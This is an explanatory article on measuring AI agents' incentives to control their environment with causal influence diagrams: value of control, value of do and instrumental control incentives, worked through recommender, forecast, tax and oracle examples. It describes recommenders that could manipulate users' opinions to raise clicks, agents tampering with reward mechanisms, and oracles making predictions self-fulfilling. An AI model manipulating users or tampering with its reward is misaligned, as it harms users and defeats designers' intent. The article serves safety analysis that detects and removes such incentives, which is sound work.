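# Measuring how strongly an AI agent is driven to control part of its environment: value of control and instrumental control incentives in influence diagrams

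## What an influence diagram shows about an agent, and why it gives no amounts

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision. Its nodes stand for the decision, the utility the decision-maker pursues, and whatever else matters in the situation. Arrows into the decision show what the decision-maker observes before choosing, and all other arrows show direct causes. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better decisions when the choice is hard. AI safety researchers instead use them to work out what an AI system with a known objective stands to gain, and from what.

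An AI agent often gains by influencing its environment. Most of that influence is what the agent was built for, but some is unwelcome. An agent that collects reward may get more by tampering with the mechanism that issues it, and an agent that collects clicks may get more by changing the people who click. An influence diagram can show that such an opportunity exists. Anyone deciding whether to approve the system will also want to know how much the agent could gain from that opportunity, which the diagram alone cannot show.

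### The recommender as a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a content recommender, an algorithm that picks a series of posts to show a user and whose objective is clicks. The designers want it to suit the posts to each user's interests without feeding the user polarising material to make their clicks more predictable. The paper's diagram of this example has five nodes.

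| Node | Kind | What points into it |
|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | Other variable | Nothing |
| Model of original opinions | Other variable | Original user opinions |
| Posts to show | Decision | Model of original opinions |
| Influenced user opinions | Other variable | Original user opinions; posts to show |
| Clicks | Utility | Posts to show; influenced user opinions |

A decision node represents something the agent chooses. A utility node represents a number the agent tries to maximise, or adds to the others and maximises as a sum if there are several. No arrows leave a utility node. Every other node is an ordinary variable, which the agent may or may not be able to see or affect. The arrows may not form a cycle, so the user's opinions, which both affect the posts and are affected by them, need one node for before the posts and another for afterwards.

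The nodes with arrows into the decision are the agent's observations. Here the only one is the model of the user's original opinions. The diagram has no arrow from original opinions to posts because the recommender has only an estimate of what the user thinks.

The posts affect clicks by two routes. The first is direct, because people click on what interests them. The second runs through users' influenced opinions, and the designers worry about this one. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent might use the second route because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions.

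Researchers still use influence diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and divides them in the same way into decisions, utilities and variables that describe the environment.

### From arrows to functions

The arrow from posts to influenced opinions means that posts can affect opinions. It doesn't specify how, so the diagram is the same whether posts shift opinions slightly or change them completely.

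A structural causal influence model adds to the diagram a function for every variable except the decision, and a random input for every variable. Each function calculates its variable's value from the values of the variable's direct causes and its random input. The random inputs are independent of one another and have a known probability distribution. They represent everything the diagram leaves out, such as how well the user slept or what was on the news that morning. Everitt and colleagues credit the construction to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it in 2002, and they restrict it to variables with finitely many possible values.

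The decision has no function until the agent provides one. That function is the agent's policy. It maps each possible observation to a choice, so for the recommender it is a rule about which posts to show for each state of the opinion model. The decision also has a random input of its own, so a policy can randomise. Once a policy is in place the model is complete. Every variable has a probability distribution, and the total utility U has an expected value, written E_π[U] for a policy π. An optimal policy is any policy that makes this value as high as possible, and several may tie. The value they reach is

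V* = max_π E_π[U],

the highest expected total utility that any policy can reach in the model as it stands.

V* depends on the functions, the random inputs and what the agent gets to observe. If one of these is changed and the agent finds its best policy again, V* may change, and the size of that change measures how much the alteration was worth to the agent. Decision analysts have long measured the value of information in this way. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in the fourth post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, illustrate it with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The value of seeing the weather is the difference between his expected utility when he sees it and when he does not. The comparison makes sense only if Mr Jones adapts his watering to what he knows, and the same condition will apply to AI agents.

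### Interventions and counterfactuals

Measuring control, unlike measuring information, means altering how a variable gets its value. This takes four operations, which a simplified recommender can illustrate. Its variables are the posts D (political or apolitical), the user's opinion O, and the clicks U. Posts affect opinion, and both affect clicks.

A hard intervention sets a variable to one fixed value, regardless of its causes. Under do(O = calm), the constant "calm" replaces the function for opinion, so the user stays calm no matter what the recommender shows.

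A soft intervention replaces the rule by which a variable depends on its causes with a new one. For example, opinion would still respond to the posts, but political posts might now soothe a user they used to agitate. The new rule can use only the variable's existing causes and its random input, so it cannot make opinion depend on something that has no arrow into it.

A potential response is the value a variable would take if some intervention had happened. For example, O_d is the opinion the user would hold if the recommender had shown posts of type d. When d is "apolitical", O_d is defined even for a user who in fact saw political posts.

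A nested counterfactual feeds one potential response into another. U_{O_d} is the number of clicks on the posts the user actually saw, if the user's opinion were the one that post d would have produced. To calculate it:

1. Fix all the random inputs. This amounts to picking one particular user on one particular day.
2. Run the model with the decision set to d. Note the opinion that results and discard the rest.
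3. Run the model again with the same random inputs and with the decision that the agent's policy really makes, but force the opinion to the value from step 2. The clicks in this run are U_{O_d}.

If the real posts are political and d is "apolitical", the answer is how often the user would click on political posts while holding the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones. This keeps the posts' direct appeal and removes only their effect through the user's opinions, so the operation is useful for isolating one channel of influence among several.

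The model needs functions and random inputs, rather than only a table of probabilities, because steps 2 and 3 concern the same user. Suppose half of the users shown political posts are agitated afterwards, and so are half of those shown apolitical posts. These frequencies are consistent with a population in which the kind of post makes no difference to anyone, but also with one in which every user would have felt the opposite after the other kind of post. The functions distinguish these cases because they determine how each user would have responded to either kind of post, which a table of probabilities does not.

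This precise definition makes the quantity harder to measure. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) discusses a closely related quantity, the clicks a user would give if their preferences had not shifted, and points out that nobody can observe it, because real users click according to the preferences they have. Experiments cannot recover it either without added assumptions. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues that gives one natural set of assumptions, under which gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction reveal the hidden opinion. Any number built on a nested counterfactual relies on some assumptions of this sort, and readers should ask what they are.

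### The missing amounts

The cut-down recommender also shows why we cannot determine the strength of an incentive from the arrows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that political posts agitate every user, apolitical posts calm every user, and a calm user averages 10 clicks a session whichever posts appear. If an agitated user averages 10.01 clicks, the best policy is to show political posts, V* is 10.01, and the agent gains 0.01 clicks a session by agitating users. If an agitated user averages 15 clicks, the best policy is the same, but the gain is 5 clicks, half of a calm user's average.

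If the agitated user's average is 5 instead, the agent does best by keeping people calm, and V* is 10. If the average is exactly 10, opinion makes no difference to clicks. All four versions fit the same diagram, since an arrow permits one variable to depend on another without requiring it to. The diagram therefore does not determine whether there is an incentive, or its size or direction.

The people who developed the method acknowledge this limit. Everitt and colleagues describe their reliance on structure as both a strength and a weakness. It lets them draw formal conclusions about a system when the quantitative relationships are unknown, but the results do not help with "subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". Three years later, Carey writes that the output of a graphical test "says nothing of the strength of incentive present", and that establishing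 that strength requires detailed knowledge of how strong the causal relationships are. Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work.

The journal-length version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds to the framework a concept for side effects, meaning variables that an agent will affect whether or not it gains by doing so. It also outlines how to handle several decisions at once, but its tests are still graphical.

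For some purposes, a yes-or-no answer is enough. If no route leads from the decision through a delicate variable to utility, the agent cannot gain by using that variable, so there is no incentive to measure. Designers need amounts when they have to choose between two designs whose diagrams both permit the unwanted incentive. For example, a team that wants its recommender to manipulate people less might either cap the number of political posts per day or count only the clicks in the first minute of a session. Either change might help a great deal or hardly at all, but neither removes the route from posts through opinions to clicks, so the two look the same on the diagram.

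*MONA* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise reward over a whole sequence of steps, with a method that optimises one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term effects. When the ordinary agent picks an action, its diagram permits an incentive to control the state that the action produces and every later state and reward. The one-step agent's diagram rules out an incentive to control those later states and rewards, so the diagrams are enough to establish that difference. Both diagrams permit an incentive to control the state that the action produces, but they don't show which method makes that incentive weaker.

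Getting the amounts takes more knowledge than drawing the graph. The arrows often follow from the designers' choices about what the agent observes and what it earns utility for. But someone has to estimate effects the designers didn't choose, such as how far a week of political posts moves a user's opinion. Carey thinks the graphical tests are best suited to cases where experts know which variables affect which but not the exact relationships. Carey adds that with abundant experimental data, one might compute safety properties directly, without incentive concepts. Most proposed systems probably fall between these two cases, with a reliable graph and rough estimates of the functions. For those systems, a calculated incentive is useful as long as it is reported with the uncertainty in the estimates.

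The question "How strongly is the agent driven to control this variable?" is ambiguous. It can mean how much the agent would gain from more control over the variable than it has, which is the value of control. It can also mean how much the agent gains from the control it already has, which is what the size of an instrumental control incentive measures. Everitt and colleagues draw the underlying distinction between a variable that is useful to control and one that is possible to control. In the recommender example, the user's original opinions may be very useful to control, because a user who arrived with more convenient opinions might click more. But the posts come too late to change those opinions, so the agent's existing control is worth nothing, even though it could gain a lot from more control.

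The invented model with 15 clicks is the reverse case. A third of the clicks come from users' agitation, but giving the agent full control of opinion would not increase V*, because political posts already agitate every user.

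## Choosing between forcing a value and changing a rule

An agent with more control over a variable might be able to fix it at one value, or to choose how it responds to its causes. Decision analysts call the gain from forcing a value the value of do, and the gain from choosing the rule the value of control. A shop that orders stock according to a sales forecast gains nothing if the forecast reads "high" every week, but it could gain a lot if the forecast read "high" only when demand was about to be high. The value of do can be negative for a variable whose value of control is positive, so anyone who quotes a figure has to say which measure it is.

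### The wizard's price

Both measures, like influence diagrams themselves, come from decision analysis. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave an algorithm that finds the best policy from an influence diagram without first turning it into a decision tree. An analyst can then change one part of the diagram, solve it again and compare the two answers. Everitt and colleagues trace the value of control to Shachter's paper and to a 1990 chapter by James Matheson. In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (2005), David and James Matheson treated observing a variable and controlling it as two kinds of change to the same model, and corrected the way analysts had been calculating the value of control.

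Analysts usually explain the value of control with two imaginary helpers. A clairvoyant will answer one question for a fee, and the value of information is the most a decision maker should pay for the answer. A wizard will perform one miracle for a fee. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, define the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay the wizard to set the distribution of an uncertain variable in the best possible way. They calculate that price by solving the diagram with and without the miracle and subtracting. This gives the right price if, as they assume throughout, the decision maker cares about the total value or an exponential function of it.

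O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, part of a handbook for managers, gives the same account but adds that neither information nor control has any value unless the decision maker is willing to change the decision. This is true only of information, since a farmer would pay for rain even if the planting plan stayed the same.

When the decision maker is an AI agent, the designers calculate the value of control and interpret it differently. It is the amount of utility the agent would give up for the wizard's help, so a high value for a delicate variable is a warning. The wizard may have powers that the agent lacks, so the value covers what an agent would like to control, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* puts it, whether or not the agent can.

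### The two formulas

Write U_x for total utility under the hard intervention do(X = x), and U_g for total utility under a soft intervention that gives X the rule g. Then

VoD(X) = max_x max_π E_π[U_x] − V*

VoC(X) = max_g max_π E_π[U_g] − V*

The first line is the value of do and the second is the value of control. Everitt and colleagues only test whether the value of control is positive, which it is if the best combination of policy and rule achieves a value above V*. Subtracting V* from that value gives the amount.

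In both formulas the agent adapts its policy to what has happened to X, as Mr Jones adapted his watering to the weather. A calculation that held the policy fixed would miss most of the benefit of a better sensor, because the agent would keep treating the sensor's readings as unreliable.

Shachter and Heckerman formulate the value of control slightly differently. They treat the rule for X as an uncertain variable, called a mapping variable, whose values are complete functions from X's causes to X. Controlling X then means forcing the mapping variable to its best value. Their rules are deterministic, while a soft intervention may also use X's random input to randomise. Both versions give the same value of control because, for any fixed policy, the expected utility of a randomised rule is an average over deterministic rules and so cannot exceed that of the best one.

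Neither formula needs the nested counterfactuals of the previous section. Both need only the probability of each value of a variable given its causes, provided that the arrows really are causal. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) accordingly defines the soft intervention as a change to X's table of conditional probabilities, without structural functions. Experiments can estimate these tables, so the value of do and the value of control are easier to determine from data than any quantity that depends on how a particular user would have reacted to something else.

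Two facts follow directly from the definitions.

1. **The value of control is never negative.** The old rule is one of the rules the agent may choose. If it keeps that rule and its old policy, it gets V*, so the best combination gives at least V*.
2. **The value of control is never less than the value of do.** "Always take the value x" is also a rule, one that ignores X's causes. Every hard intervention is therefore among the soft interventions, and the best of the larger set is at least as good as the best of the smaller.

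The first argument does not carry over to the value of do, because the old rule usually isn't a constant, and an agent that must force some value may have to give up something useful. If the agent is also allowed to leave X alone, it can always get V*, and the quantity becomes max(0, VoD(X)). Shachter and Heckerman's interventions include an "idle" setting, which means no intervention, so their value is zero where the plain subtraction gives a negative number. Both conventions are reasonable, but mixing them in one table of results will mislead readers.

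According to Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, Lu and Druzdzel (2002), in *Causal Models, Value of Intervention, and Search for Opportunities*, introduced the name "value of intervention" for the value of control and argued, "seemingly incorrectly", that their notion was more general. The doubt looks justified for single variables, because a soft intervention can already give X any distribution for each setting of its causes, including one that fixes X at a constant. A more general intervention would have to change several variables at once or give X a cause it didn't have before.

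The names cause more practical trouble than the dispute does. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" because they thought "control" implied something the agent could do from inside the model. *Agent Incentives* returned to the older name two years later. Readers who meet any of these terms in someone else's analysis can check the formula to see which concept is meant.

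### A forecast that is worth improving

Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the difference between the two measures with a business that must choose its inventory after seeing a demand forecast but before knowing demand. In a version with invented numbers, demand is high or low with equal probability, and the forecast is right 70% of the time in either case. The business stocks for high or low demand and gets a utility of 1 if the stock matches demand and 0 if it doesn't.

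As things stand, the agent's best policy is to follow the forecast, so V* is 0.7. Demand is the forecast's only cause and has two values, so there are just four deterministic rules to try. (The number grows very quickly with the number of causes.)

| Rule for the forecast | Agent's best policy | Expected utility | Gain over V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule, right 70% of the time | Follow the forecast | 0.7 | 0 |
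| Always "high" | Any | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Always "low" | Any | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Always right | Follow the forecast | 1 | 0.3 |
| Always wrong | Do the opposite | 1 | 0.3 |

A forecast that always reads "high" gives the agent no information about demand, so the agent has to guess and is right half the time. The value of do is therefore 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. If the agent may leave the forecast alone, the value is zero, the figure Shachter and Heckerman give. The value of control is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

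The last row shows why the agent has to choose its policy and the rule together. A forecast that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, as long as the agent knows to do the opposite. If the agent kept following the forecast, its expected utility would be 0.

The value of control here equals the value of learning demand. An agent that saw demand before ordering would always match it, and would gain the same 0.3. Shachter and Heckerman point out that the two are equal only if the forecast has at least as many possible values as demand. If demand had four equally likely levels and the forecast could only read "high" or "low", the agent could plan for only two of the four levels. No rule could take it above 0.5, while knowing demand would take it to 1.

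The 0.3 also depends on the source of the forecast's errors in the model. In the version above, demand feeds directly into the forecast and the errors come from the forecast's random input, so a better rule can remove them. If the forecast instead repeats last month's sales, and those sales match this month's demand 70% of the time, the agent sees the same forecasts with the same accuracy, and V* is still 0.7. But the value of control falls to zero, because a new rule may use only last month's sales and can't make the forecast more informative about demand than those sales are. No one could distinguish these two models from records of forecasts and demand alone, so someone judging a figure for the value of control should check which arrows enter the variable and what evidence supports them.

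The forecast example also applies to sensors in AI systems. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Forcing the step count to 10,000 every day would only hide the person's actual activity from the system. Updating the tracker's firmware to count steps more accurately would let the system give better advice. A positive value of control over a sensor may therefore mean only that the agent would benefit from a more accurate reading.

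The value of do can also be negative when the agent learns nothing from the variable, if the variable already adapts usefully by itself. For example, a heater switches on when it is cold and off when it is warm, cold and warm weather are equally likely, and utility is 1 when the heater suits the weather and 0 otherwise. The existing rule gives an expected utility of 1. Forcing the heater permanently on gives 0.5, so the value of do is −0.5. The value of control is zero because no rule can beat the existing one.

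*The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, gives a larger example in which controlling a variable without enough information lowers expected utility. An agent receives reports that may indicate a fire, can check for smoke at a utility loss of 20, and must decide whether to call for help. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent controls whether there is smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, its expected utility drops to −23.2, because smoke that the agent makes or suppresses is no longer a sign of fire. If it knows whether there is a fire when it controls the smoke, its expected utility rises to −2.0.

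That rise of 20.6 should not go into a table as the value of control in the sense used here. In the textbook's version, the agent itself learns whether there is a fire and calls when there is one, and the textbook attributes the gain to this knowledge. A soft intervention lets the rule for smoke depend on fire, but the agent still has to find out about the smoke in the usual way, with the usual penalty. The textbook advises stating explicitly what information will be available to whoever controls the variable. Anyone comparing figures from two analyses needs to check this first.

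### Learning a good value and causing it

Some decision analysts, among them Ronald Howard, were uneasy about wizards, because it can be hard to imagine anyone forcing a variable to a value. Howard suggested a more passive measure, the value of revelation: how much better off the decision maker would be on observing that the variable had taken its most desirable value. In symbols,

VoR(X) = max_x max_π E_π[U | X = x] − V*,

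where the bar means "given that the agent has observed". It applies only to variables that the agent's decisions cannot affect, since otherwise the agent would be observing the result of a choice it had not yet made.

Observing a value can be very different from causing it. In Shachter and Heckerman's income tax example, a person who can choose to pay no tax keeps all of their income, while a person who learns that they will pay no tax has quite possibly lost their job.

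In that example, suppose income is 100 or 0 with equal probability, and the tax is 30 on an income of 100 and nothing on an income of 0. Utility is disposable income, and there is no decision to make, so V* is the average of 70 and 0, which is 35.

- Forcing the tax to zero raises the average to 50, so the value of do is 15.
- Choosing the whole tax rule also gives 50, because the lowest tax is best at either income. The value of control is 15 too.
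- Learning that the tax is zero means learning that income is zero, and lowers the expectation by 35. The best news is a tax bill of 30, which raises it by 35. The value of revelation is therefore 35.

Someone who used the value of revelation to decide what to do would wrongly conclude that the person should try to pay more tax. Anyone who estimates a variable's worth from logs risks the same mistake. For example, a recommender's records might show more clicks from users who arrive with strong opinions. But those users may also have more free time, and giving busy people strong opinions might not produce any extra clicks.

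The mistake comes from Ezawa's *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (1994), which states that the value of controlling a variable equals the value of the best piece of evidence one could receive about it. This is in effect the value of revelation. The paper applies the proposition to an example from Matheson's 1990 chapter, in which a space agency can send a craft to Mars or Venus. The best choice is Venus, with an expected value of 56. One possible piece of evidence, with probability 0.6, would raise that value by 44, and the other, with probability 0.4, would lower it by 46. The weighted average of these changes is 8, which is the value of perfect information. The paper reports the larger change, 44, as the value of control.

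This shortcut works if the uncertain variable has no causes in the diagram, because observing its value and setting it are then equivalent. In the tax example, however, the shortcut gives a value of control of 35, when the correct answer is 15.

### When forcing a value is good enough

Forcing a value is much simpler to analyse than choosing a rule, because there are far fewer values than rules. Shachter and Heckerman prove that the two give the same answer whenever X d-separates its causes from utility.

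D-separation is a graph test for whether one variable can carry information about another, given the variables already known. It applies to every path between the two variables, regardless of the directions of the arrows. A known variable blocks any path that runs through it as a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the middle variable blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and learning one gives no further information about the other.

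The case of meeting arrows is the least intuitive. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use a standard example in which either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated. But once the alarm has rung, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

The theorem's condition means that once the value of X is known, its causes give no further information about utility. For any fixed policy, let h(x) be the expected utility when X takes the value x. Under the condition, h(x) is the same whatever caused X. A rule g produces different values of X in different circumstances, so its expected utility is a weighted average of the h(x). This average can't exceed the largest h(x), which the agent can get by always forcing X to the value that gives it. Choosing a rule therefore can't achieve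 more expected utility than forcing a value. The value of revelation also matches under this condition, because seeing X gives no extra information about what produced it.

Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the theorem with a disease, where exposure causes infection and infection affects health. If exposure affects health only through infection, it is irrelevant to health once we know whether the person is infected. The best infection status is then the same for everybody, so a wizard who can only force one value is as useful as one who can tailor the value to each person.

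The forecast fails the condition because demand affects both the forecast and, directly, profit, and knowing the forecast doesn't block that direct path. The recommender's diagram fails it too, since posts affect the user's opinion and also affect clicks directly. The recommender's designers therefore can't assume that the gain from forcing an opinion equals the gain from choosing how opinions respond to posts.

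The theorem's condition is sufficient for the two measures to be equal, but not necessary. In the tax example, income affects disposable income directly as well as through the tax, so it fails the condition, yet both measures came to 15 because the same tax was best at every income. When a diagram fails the condition, finding out whether the measures differ requires calculating them.

A variable with no causes always passes this test, because a rule with nothing to depend on is a constant. In the fire example from artint.info, tampering with the alarm has no causes. The textbook suggests calculating the value of controlling it to work out what security guards would be worth. Control raises the agent's expected utility from −22.6 to −20.7, a gain of 1.9. The agent would gain 1.7 from only knowing whether anyone had tampered when it decides whether to check for smoke, so a tampering sensor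 could provide most of the guards' benefit.

Shachter and Heckerman mainly consider decisions that people make before observing anything. An AI agent usually observes something first, so its diagram contains paths that run through the decision. Shachter and Heckerman suggest replacing each decision with a definite policy before checking for d-separation. With a single decision, this only requires treating the decision as an ordinary variable whose causes are the agent's observations, and including the paths through it.

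### Wishes with side effects

All these calculations assume that the wizard acts directly only on X. Shachter and Heckerman call an intervention direct if it changes other variables only by changing its target. They call it atomic if, in addition, it can set the target to any value or leave it alone. Matheson and Matheson call the same two properties "pure" and "perfect".

The standard warning is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a magic paw for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. He wanted a direct intervention on wealth, but the wish also had an arrow to his family's safety. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and his son's life 1,000. The value of do for wealth is correctly calculated as 10, but making the wish leaves him 990 worse off.

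Ordinary actions often have side effects too. A software upgrade that fixes bugs may introduce new ones, so the fixes are only part of its effect on the system's quality. Incentive payments may raise sales but also come out of profits. Shachter and Heckerman's remedy is to add the real action to the diagram as its own decision, with an arrow to everything it affects, and to calculate the value of that decision.

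The same remedy applies to an AI agent. If the agent can reach a variable only by an action that also alerts its operators, the value of control may greatly overstate what it would gain from trying. If the action also brings other benefits, the value of control may understate the gain. To help find the missing arrows, Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, suggest asking whether the choice of action would still change anything else if the target stayed as it is. In their experience, decision makers are comfortable answering such questions. If the answer is yes, the action isn't a direct intervention on the target.

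Real control is also often weaker than the wizard's. In the forecast example, making the forecast perfect is worth 0.3, but raising its accuracy from 70% to 75% is worth only 0.05. Matheson and Matheson give each imperfect intervention a quality score between 0 and 1, partly so that analysts can compare interventions across problems with very different units. They also wanted to prevent bad recommendations when perfect control is worth a lot but slightly imperfect control is worth very little.

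## Using the graph to rule incentives out before calculating

Before estimating any functions, an analyst can use the diagram to find variables whose value of control or instrumental control incentive must be zero. Everitt and colleagues give a test for each quantity, and both involve checking for a directed path, which follows every arrow forward. If a variable fails a test, the corresponding quantity is zero in every model that fits the diagram, so the analyst does not need to calculate it.

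### Observations that cannot help

The test for value of control starts by removing observations that are no use to the agent. In the full version of the example by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones knows the weather forecast and whether the newspaper arrived that morning when he decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and his utility is how green the grass is. Both the forecast and the newspaper have arrows into the sprinkler decision, but Mr Jones has no reason to water differently when the newspaper comes.

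An observation is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from every utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and all the other observations. The newspaper's only path to the grass runs through the sprinkler decision, which is treated as known, so the newspaper is nonrequisite. The forecast has a second path, back to the weather and then forward to the grass. Mr Jones doesn't observe the weather, so nothing blocks that path and the forecast is requisite.

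Whether an observation is requisite depends on what else the agent observes. If Mr Jones could see the weather before deciding, the forecast would give him no further information and would become nonrequisite. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues consider a version of the fitness tracker that reports both a step count and an estimate of walking distance. The estimate is calculated only from the step count, so a system that sees the step count can ignore the estimate.

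Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. This never lowers V*, because some optimal policy ignores those observations. For example, Mr Jones can turn any optimal policy into one that ignores the newspaper by acting every day as the original policy prescribes for days when the newspaper comes. Given the forecast and his choice, the newspaper provides no further information about the grass. The best choice for a given forecast when the newspaper comes is therefore equally good when it doesn't, so the new policy also achieves V*.

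An analyst can delete all the nonrequisite links at once. Deleting every observation that has zero value when calculated individually can be a mistake. If Mr Jones followed two weather services that always agreed, he would lose nothing by giving up either one, but he would lose something by giving up both. Using the graphical definition avoids this mistake because both forecasts are requisite, since each has an open path through the weather to the grass.

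### The test for value of control

A variable can have positive value of control only if a directed path runs from it to a utility node in the minimal reduction. The weather meets this condition because it affects the grass, and the forecast meets it because it affects the sprinkler, which affects the grass. The grass meets it trivially because it is the utility. The newspaper does not meet it because its only path used the deleted link. An older test, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Shachter's 1986 paper, required only a directed path in the original diagram, so it would not have ruled out the newspaper.

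The test is sound because, when X has no such path, giving it a new rule cannot raise the agent's utility above V*. The new rule uses only X's existing causes, so the altered model has the same diagram, and one of its optimal policies ignores the nonrequisite observations. Under that policy, X cannot affect utility, so the agent would get the same utility if X still had its old rule, and no policy gets more than V* under the old rule. The value of do is also zero, because an agent that ignores the nonrequisite observations can get V* in the original model and still gets V* when someone forces X to a fixed value.

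The test is also complete, which in Carey's definition means it rules out an incentive whenever the diagram alone is enough to do so. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any diagram in which X passes, a model in which the value of control is positive. They use two constructions, depending on the path.

- **The path avoids the decision.** Let X be 0, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility is then 0. An agent that could set X to 1 would get a utility of 1.
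- **The path runs through the decision.** In the simplest case, a hidden coin is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent chooses +1 or −1, and utility is the product of the two. The agent observes the coin multiplied by X. If X is 0, the observation is always 0 and the agent can only guess, for an expected utility of 0. If the agent could set X to 1, it would see the coin, match it every time, and get 1.

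Everitt, Ortega and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting control, which correspond to these constructions. An agent may want to control a variable for its direct effect on utility or to get better information for its decision. Mr Jones would like to control the weather for its direct effect on the grass. He would like to control the forecast only for information, because it affects the grass only through his decision. When every path from a sensitive variable to utility runs through the decision, the agent could gain from controlling that variable only by making better-informed choices. The analyst can learn this from the graph before estimating any functions.

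Value of control needs a separate test from value of information, because information can travel against the direction of an arrow, unlike influence. In another version of the fitness example, exercise makes gym clothes dirty. A system that recommends calories could learn about exercise from seeing the clothes, but it would gain nothing by making them dirty.

### The test for an instrumental control incentive

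The value-of-control test fails to rule out many variables that the agent cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it could not make that happen. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive only for variables that its decision can influence.

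A variable can have an instrumental control incentive only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The variable may also be the utility node at the end of the path. In Mr Jones's diagram, only the grass meets this condition, because his decision affects nothing else.

If no path leads from the decision to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent does. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. The test is sound because, in both cases, making X respond as if the agent had decided differently leaves utility unchanged for every setting of the random inputs. This is true under any policy, so the result also covers badly trained agents.

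To show completeness, Everitt and colleagues again build a model. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, that 0 would be copied along the rest of the path and utility would be 0.

Every variable that passes this test also passes the test for value of control. The part of the path from X to utility is downstream of the decision, and the diagram has no cycles, so that part contains no arrow into the decision. The minimal reduction deletes only such arrows, so it leaves the path from X to utility intact. An analyst can therefore test for value of control first and then apply this test only to the variables that pass.

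This ordering doesn't apply to the amounts. In the invented example of a recommender whose agitated users click 15 times, opinion passes both tests, but additional control over it is worth nothing even though the agent's existing influence over it is worth a lot.

### Two systems put through the tests

The recommender observes only its model of the user's original opinions. This model is informative about those opinions, which affect the clicks through the influenced opinions. The observation is therefore requisite, and the minimal reduction is the original diagram.

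| Variable | Path to clicks | Value of control possible? | Path from posts through the variable to clicks | Instrumental control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | Through influenced opinions | Yes | None | No |
| Model of original opinions | Through posts | Yes | None | No |
| Influenced user opinions | Direct | Yes | Posts → influenced opinions → clicks | Yes |
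| Clicks | The utility itself | Yes | Posts → clicks | Yes |

All four variables pass the test for value of control, so that test rules none of them out. The instrumental-control test leaves only clicks and influenced opinions. The designers want the recommender to pursue clicks, so only influenced opinions are worrying, and they need to calculate how much the agent gains from its existing influence only for that variable.

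These results apply only to the period that the diagram covers. If the recommender earned clicks over many days, today's posts could influence tomorrow's opinions, which would feed into the next opinion model. That model would lie on a path from today's decision to future clicks, so it would pass the graphical test. In *MONA*'s diagram of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the later states pass for the same reason.

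Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give another example, a system that answers questions about the future and is rewarded for correct answers. If people act on its answers, the system may be able to make them come true. For instance, a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy could cause the bankruptcy by scaring off investors. The diagram has a path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward, so the state of the world passes both tests.

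A proposal by Stuart Armstrong, the counterfactual oracle, breaks this path by flipping a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later gets 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. With a separate diagram for each outcome, the tests give these results:

- **Heads.** Nothing affects the reward, so the state of the world fails both tests.
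- **Tails.** The state of the world still affects the reward, so it passes the test for value of control. But the answer can't affect the world, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

### What a pass does and doesn't establish

A variable that passes a test has the incentive in at least one model that fits the diagram, but not necessarily in the analyst's own model. A pass can therefore be misleading, as it is for the counterfactual oracle if a single diagram covers both outcomes of the coin toss, with the coin as an extra variable. That diagram needs an arrow from the answer to the world, because people read the answer when the coin lands heads, and an arrow from the world to the reward, because the reward depends on the world when the coin lands tails. The state of the world then passes the instrumental-control test, but the incentive is zero because the two arrows never operate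 together. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change in this way are hard to express in causal diagrams.

Carey's thesis leaves open how often an incentive is present when the diagram permits it. Carey suggests that someone might prove a result like Christopher Meek's from 1995, which showed that variables that are not d-separated are statistically dependent in almost all models. Such variables can be independent only if their effects cancel exactly, and a slight change to the probabilities would usually prevent that.

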